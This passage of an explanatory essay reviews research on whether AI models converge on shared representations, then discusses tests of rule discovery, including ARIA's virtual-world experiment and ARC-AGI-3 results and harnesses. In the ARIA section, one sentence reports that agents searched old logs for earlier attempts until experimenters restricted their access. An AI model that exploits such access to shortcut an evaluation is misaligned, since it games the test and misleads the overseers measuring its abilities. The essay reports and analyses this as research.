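Later studies disagree about how much of this similarity is real. Some measures of similarity rise with the size of the network even when there is no real similarity. If two networks describe each item with thousands of numbers and the researcher has only a thousand items, some of those numbers will match by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

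Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures. They repeated this many times and found a threshold τ that only about one shuffled score in twenty exceeded. The corrected score is

(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if the original score *s* is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.2. One widely used measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two whole tables of similarities. Before the correction, CKA scores between vision and language models had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was. Afterwards it was 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues found no systematic rise with size. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks come to agree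 on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. If they are right, the calculation that placed the zebra at exactly (−5, 0) asks too much of real networks, though "near the horse" might survive.

Even the agreement on neighbours may be rough. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that a collection of only 1,024 pictures may contain few cars, so a vision model and a language model match a photograph of a car to the same ones. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the share of the ten nearest neighbours in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but less than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, still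 scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

The score stayed stable when the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1 per cent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues therefore think that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange things within them differently. Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this difference. Longer captions narrowed the gap to same-medium pairs, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

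They also found that among recent language models, better models no longer agree more with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. With the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a language model's score on a test of general knowledge and its agreement with vision models was 0.46. With careful captions written by people it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after a program had cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement didn't rise significantly with skill at mathematics, which depends less on knowing what things look like. With the better captions, agreement scores between vision and language models passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same medium.

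Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their result supports the trend only for the broad categories that Koepke and colleagues already accept. This suggests that a language model could help a vision model find the right region for a missing concept, but often not the right spot within it.

### Carrying a concept from one system to another

A more demanding test is whether embeddings from one system can be translated into another's. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with programs that turn text into embeddings. They trained a translator on a million embeddings from each of two programs, made from different passages, so it never saw the same passage in both forms. They trained it to produce embeddings that another network couldn't distinguish from real ones, to keep the distances between passages, and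 to recover each original embedding after translating it there and back.

In tests on batches of 8,192 new passages, the translated embedding was closest to the correct target for between 82 and 100 per cent of passages, depending on the pair of embedding programs. Guessing would almost never succeed. Translation also preserved the meaning of terms like "alveolar periostitis", a dental disease that the translator's training text never mentioned. The embedding programs may well have been trained on text about it, in which case the translator was extending its mapping to a disease that both programs could already represent.

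These impressive results came from favourable conditions. All the passages came from one collection, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several training runs because many failed. When they used 10,000 embeddings from one of the programs instead of a million, success for one pair fell from about 92 per cent to 1 per cent. Success was also much lower for CLIP, a program trained on captioned images, ranging from almost nothing to 72 per cent.

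Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, come closer to the zebra example. For each word, they found the direction inside a language model that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation that maps these directions from one model to another, then tested it on 300 other words. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and much more than that of "carburetor". The mapped directions' effects on other words correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the model's own directions for the same words.

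Murphy and Brostow also tested image classifiers trained only on photographs sorted into 1,000 numbered categories, without any text. A rotation fitted on nearly 600 category names also translated 120 other categories in all 437 pairs of models. Adding a translated direction to a classifier multiplied the odds of the right category by about 20. On the logarithmic scale that Murphy and Brostow use, this was only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own direction. Here too, the translation identified the group of related categories more easily than the exact category. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, and the right category rose more than all of them in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent by chance.

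The brain can serve as one of the two systems. In *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*, Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to turn brain scans of people looking at photographs into input for the language model Llama 3.1, which then described what the person was seeing. For one participant, they trained three more versions of the decoder, leaving out every scan made while the participant looked at a zebra, a surfer or an aeroplane.

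The decoder trained without zebras described zebra scenes as containing a horse or a giraffe, often in the right surroundings, such as a savanna. When Bosch and colleagues asked it to choose between a zebra, a surfer and an aeroplane, it was right every time it gave a valid answer. So was the decoder trained without surfers. The one trained without aeroplanes was right 58.3 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent for guessing. A decoder trained without any of the three also performed well. Unlike the others, it could not have done so by picking the one option it had never learned to recognise.

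Llama had already been trained on text about zebras, and the participant's brain evidently responded to them as something like horses. The experiment's training withheld only the link between Llama and the brain responses for zebras. The result is good evidence that such a link can extend to a category it was not built on, but neither Llama nor the participant had to form a new concept.

### The world or its human authors

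Systems could agree for reasons that have little to do with the world. Most are transformers trained on overlapping parts of the internet, by researchers who prefer methods that produce humanlike results. Huh and colleagues themselves mention this preference, along with the tendency to choose designs that suit existing computer chips.

A model's design alone can produce high similarity scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity of 0.864 for language models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and shared statistics of the data. Training could still contribute despite the lower score, by removing some of the initial similarity and adding similarity of another kind. Murphy and Brostow, using their own measure, found that learning did contribute. Their score fell from 0.78 to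 0.57 when they replaced the models' trained layers with random ones but kept the final table of words.

Human influence is harder to rule out, even between text and images, because people choose what to photograph and what to mention in captions. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories. The classifiers in Murphy and Brostow's experiment were not trained on text, but people had chosen their 1,000 categories and sorted the photographs. When Murphy and Brostow tested vision models trained without such labels, the models agreed with language models less than a version with random layers did (0.140 against 0.174). They think their method needs a model that outputs meaningful categories. They may be right, but we would also see this result if much of the agreement came from the labels. The labels can't explain all of it, because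 the models trained without them did show agreement under the ordinary measures.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models agree on fine distinctions that people also make. The models could agree because the world contains those distinctions or because people put them into the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle even what a representation is about. If a pattern in a network appears for horses and also for cows on dark nights, it could represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Finding the same pattern in another network wouldn't settle which it represents.

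Some comparisons would separate these explanations better. The historical model talkie and a modern model have few training documents in common, so agreement between them could not come from identical text, but people wrote both sets of documents. Training on recordings that nobody had selected or labelled, such as footage from fixed cameras on a plain, would remove more of the human influence. Models can also be compared with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if scaling brings models closer to reality, and brains represent the same reality, scaling should also bring models closer to brains. But human brains share the categories found in human writing, so comparing models with the brains of other animals would be a stronger test.

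Researchers could also build two simulated worlds with different regularities and train several kinds of network in each, without human labels. If networks trained in the same world resembled each other whatever their design, and differed from networks of the same design trained in the other world, the world would be the better explanation for the resemblance.

To test whether agreement extends to concepts a learner has never observed, researchers would have to withhold a concept from the learner itself, not just from the translator between models. They could train a vision model on images without zebras, use a language model to predict where zebras belong among the vision model's representations, and then show the vision model its first photograph of one. If that photograph landed much closer to the predicted place than photographs of horses or giraffes did, the vision model would have had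 a place for zebras before it saw any.

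## Tests in which the familiar regularities no longer hold

A vision model could represent zebras before seeing one only because zebras share many regularities with the animals it has seen. Researchers can also test learners on things that break the familiar regularities. If a learner generalises well because it has learned the regularities of its world, changing them should mislead it, and its wrong answers should often be ones that would have been right before the change. A learner that has also learned how to find new regularities may start out wrong, but it should improve as it gathers evidence.

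### Familiar tasks with altered rules

The first such tests of language models changed one rule of a familiar task and told the model about the change. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked models to add numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. A model that keeps using base 10 will answer 62. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but did much worse in base 9. Wu and colleagues also asked for programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Han, Pari and colleagues note in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) that many models wrote ordinary Python anyway.

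Base 9 is also harder for people, so these failures may partly reflect its difficulty. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by asking models to calculate (9/5)*x* + 32 and (7/5)*x* + 31, which take the same steps. GPT-4 did better with the first, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears far more often in text.

Han and colleagues changed the whole programming language, asking six models to write very simple programs in two languages that are rare in training data. Brainf**k has only eight commands, and Befunge places instructions on a grid where they can run in any direction. The prompt explained all the rules and gave worked examples. With ten examples, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 wrote Brainf**k programs that correctly printed two-letter words 65 per cent of the time, while no other model got above 13 per cent. No model wrote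 a working program to sort a list of five items more than 1 per cent of the time. In Befunge, every model's programs printed at least 72 per cent of the words correctly, but no model wrote a working program for factorials or Fibonacci numbers more than 2 per cent of the time.

All of these tasks are easy in Python, so what the models knew about sorting did not carry over to an unfamiliar notation. But the models may still have understood the new rules. To print the letter K in the eight-command language, for example, a program has to increase a number in memory to 75, one step at a time or with a loop, and a model could know this and still miscount.

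Neither Wu and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested a model from 2026. Han and colleagues think o1 did better because its developers had trained it by rewarding successful reasoning, a method that has since become common. The scores may therefore badly underestimate current models, although o1 did not have this lead in Befunge. The tests also gave models the new rules, so they measured whether a model could follow an unfamiliar rule rather than discover one.

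### Worlds with other laws

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the models had to discover the rules themselves. ARIA, a British research-funding agency, built five virtual worlds, one each for physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology, and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules that produced behaviour nobody would see on Earth. ARIA keeps the details secret so that future models can't learn them in training.

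The experimenters put language models in charge of an artificial scientist called Albert, which could use three to six imaginary instruments in each world. An Explorer made the first observations. A Theorist then proposed several hypotheses with an experiment for each, a Director chose which to test, and a Technician ran the experiment. The last three steps repeated until the Director submitted a theory or 24 hours had passed.

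OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the world about cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the physics, ecology or genetics world, and there were some rules that no model found. Even so, ARIA reports that scores had risen significantly over the previous six months.

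This is good evidence that a model can discover rules that differ from those it learned in training. The scoring was generous in some ways, since ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalise wrong rules, which rewards guessing, but it gave no credit for partly correct rules. In early runs, agents also searched old logs for earlier attempts, until the experimenters restricted their access. ARIA also raises the possibility that worlds that models help to build might accidentally suit models.

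ARIA reports how many rules Albert found in the physics world but doesn't describe Albert's wrong theories, so it is unclear why Albert missed the other rules. Albert may have assumed that Earth's laws applied, or it may never have run the experiments that would have revealed those rules. The wrong theories could help to settle this, because a model relying on familiar physics should propose Earth's laws more often than other mistaken ones.

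### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems adapt to new problems, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 hand-made games with no stated rules or goals. The player has to try the available actions, work out what they do, and guess what counts as winning. At least two people solved each game without training or instructions.

A model's score also depends on how quickly it learns. For each level, the score is

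(human actions ÷ model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1 per cent for the level even though it has won. At launch the benchmark for human play was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A low score can therefore mean that a model lost, or that it won slowly.

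The best model scored 0.37 per cent at launch, or 0.50 per cent in ARC Prize's revised figures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games by two models released soon afterwards to find out why they did so badly. Both often mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Pong or Breakout. In a game about combining keys, GPT-5.5 identified the game as possibly Breakout and wrote that the central object "might be the ball", according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. It then wasted its moves trying to play Breakout.

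The models also failed to connect correct observations. In another game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it should turn the container before pouring to copy the target picture.

In a third game, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character, but the first level was easy enough that it still won in 37 actions. The next level required the player to match shapes and push them. By then, Opus 4.7 had inferred that it should click on each target to fill it, and it never corrected this mistake.

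These explanations warrant some caution. GPT-5.5's output in the official test did not include its reasoning, so ARC Prize used a separate mode that encouraged the model to describe it. Coding models also did the first analysis of the recordings, though people checked the findings.

Scores then rose quickly. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5 per cent on 1 June (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on 24 July and completed five public games that no model had beaten before (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. After such gains within six months, the spring results are not good evidence that language models can only repeat familiar patterns.

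### Why one model has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra, from a different harness (the software that connects a model to a test). ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and keeps only the notes that the model writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

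Playing with the Standard harness is like playing an unfamiliar game while forgetting everything between moves except what is in a notebook. The difference matters so much that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness.

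OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much memory helps. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's overall score rose to 38.3 per cent. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers such general settings fair if every user can have them, but not harnesses built for the test.

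*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports later results that ARC Prize released in December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2 per cent. Two other models again scored very differently on the two harnesses.

| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's own features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
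| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap suggests that models on the Standard harness often fail because they lose track of what they have already found out, rather than because the rule is too hard for them. A learner can't find a new regularity without remembering enough observations to compare. But this doesn't make 99.9 per cent the "true" score, since a company might reasonably want to know how well a model does without such help.

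With the adapter and at its highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they began to win. But ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as matching human intelligence in general, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the world is much messier.

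### Applying a rule and finding one

These tests separate two abilities that usually work together, applying a stored regularity and looking for one that fits what is happening now. The ARC-AGI-3 game ar25 shows the difference well because its second level changes a rule that the player has just learned on the first.

On the first level, two shapes move as mirror images. Opus 4.8 noticed this by the fifth frame. It recorded that "Blue moved LEFT 3, Orange moved RIGHT 3", and concluded that the mirror line was at column 31. If blue is in column *x* and orange in column *x*′, then

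*x* + *x*′ = 2*a*,

where *a* is the column of the mirror line. With the line at 31, the two columns always add up to 62.

On the second level, the line can move. In an invented example, the line is now at column 28 and blue is in column 20. A player who has memorised the rule "the columns add up to 62" will confidently expect orange in column 42, but it is in column 36. If she trusts her rule too much, she may decide that orange has started to follow a different rule, or that she misread the picture.

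A player who is looking for the rule treats *a* as unknown and works out that it is now (20 + 36)/2 = 28. She can test this by moving blue three columns left, to 17, which should move orange right to 39. If orange moves left to 33, the shapes are no longer mirror images, and she has to give up the mirror rule as well as the old value of *a*.

Opus 4.7 discovered the movable line at step 227 but then began inferring nonexistent rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also detected the mirror effect, but kept returning to the possibility that the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize describes the difference as one of compression, with Opus 4.7 settling on a short but wrong description and GPT-5.5 hardly settling on one at all. When researchers let Astra write programs during a maze-like game, it did something closer to the second player's test. It began with a program for finding its way,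 added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against its observations.

Looking for a new rule also relies on old regularities. The second player assumes that the line stays in place while she tests it and that shapes don't swap colours when she isn't looking. These assumptions form an overhypothesis about games, like the belief that each bag holds marbles of a single colour. ARC Prize designed the games to keep such basic assumptions true. If nothing had carried over, searching would not have helped, as the No Free Lunch theorems imply.

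The results therefore support the weak claim, though unexpectedly, by showing that general regularities can help a learner find specific ones that contradict its training. Such regularities also make it harder to keep knowledge from a model that can run experiments, because the model can learn a rule from its effects without anyone describing it. But the games don't show that a model could have inferred their rules in advance. Every success depended on trying things out, which a learner with only a filtered set of documents can't do.

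### When a strong prior helps and when it harms

A strong prior saves a learner time on out-of-distribution inputs when the regularity behind it still holds. For example, robins have the same shape at night as during the day. But if the regularity has changed, the prior does harm when the learner has too little evidence to overcome it or doesn't look for any.

How much evidence it needs follows from Bayes's rule. Let *B* be the number of times more probable each observation is under the new rule than under the old one. After *n* independent observations,

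odds on the new rule = starting odds × *B*ⁿ.

Suppose *B* is 4. A learner that starts out 99 to 1 in favour of the old rule will favour the new one after four observations, and one that starts out 999,999 to 1 will do so after ten. So even a very strong prior needn't cause lasting trouble if the learner chooses informative experiments. But if *B* is 1, no number of observations will help. Opus 4.7 mistakenly treated its early win as confirmation of its theory, when *B* was close to 1 because the level was easy enough to win under the wrong theory as well as the right one.

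The calculation also assumes that the learner has thought of the new rule. If it hasn't, it can at best infer from contrary evidence that something is wrong. Han and colleagues suspect that training on human text limits what language models later explore. They compared two programs learning Go on a small board, one of which first imitated expert players, and concluded that imitation can restrict what a program later discovers. Go is a single game with a clear winner, so the result is only suggestive for language models.

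People can give a system a misleading prior too. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder reported a test in which Opus 4.6 used a harness built by hand for one game. It scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness had worked out the first game's rules themselves, and their strategies did not transfer to the second.

### How to tell which ability is at work

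A high score on a seemingly unfamiliar task doesn't show how the learner got it, because the learner may have seen similar tasks before. Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

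Opus 5 stated some of the rules before playing, when it could not have observed them, so they must have come from what it already knew. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on data from the same genre, but his tests can't identify the data Anthropic used and don't show that such training caused the whole rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Opus 5 also did well on many games whose details it had presumably never seen.

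Evaluators could learn more from such tests by asking the learner to predict the result of each action before it acts. A learner applying a stored rule will often be confident from the start, and its errors will match the answers that rule gives, such as 62 for the sum in base 9. A learner that is searching should make uncertain predictions at first and better ones after informative experiments. An evaluator could then change one rule without warning and count how many observations the learner needs before its predictions are right again. Asking for predictions would also have exposed Opus 4.7's teleporting theory on the level it won.

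Pairs of tasks that differ only in familiarity, like the two temperature-style formulas, would show how much a learner gains from stored rules. The two tasks in each pair have to be equally hard for someone who knows neither, or the evaluator may blame a misleading prior for errors caused by difficulty. The learner also must not have seen the answers. ARC Prize reports leading scores only on tasks it holds back from the public, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says guards against overfitting and contaminated data. Even hidden tasks become less novel as developers learn what kind of task to expect, so evaluators need to keep inventing new kinds. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.
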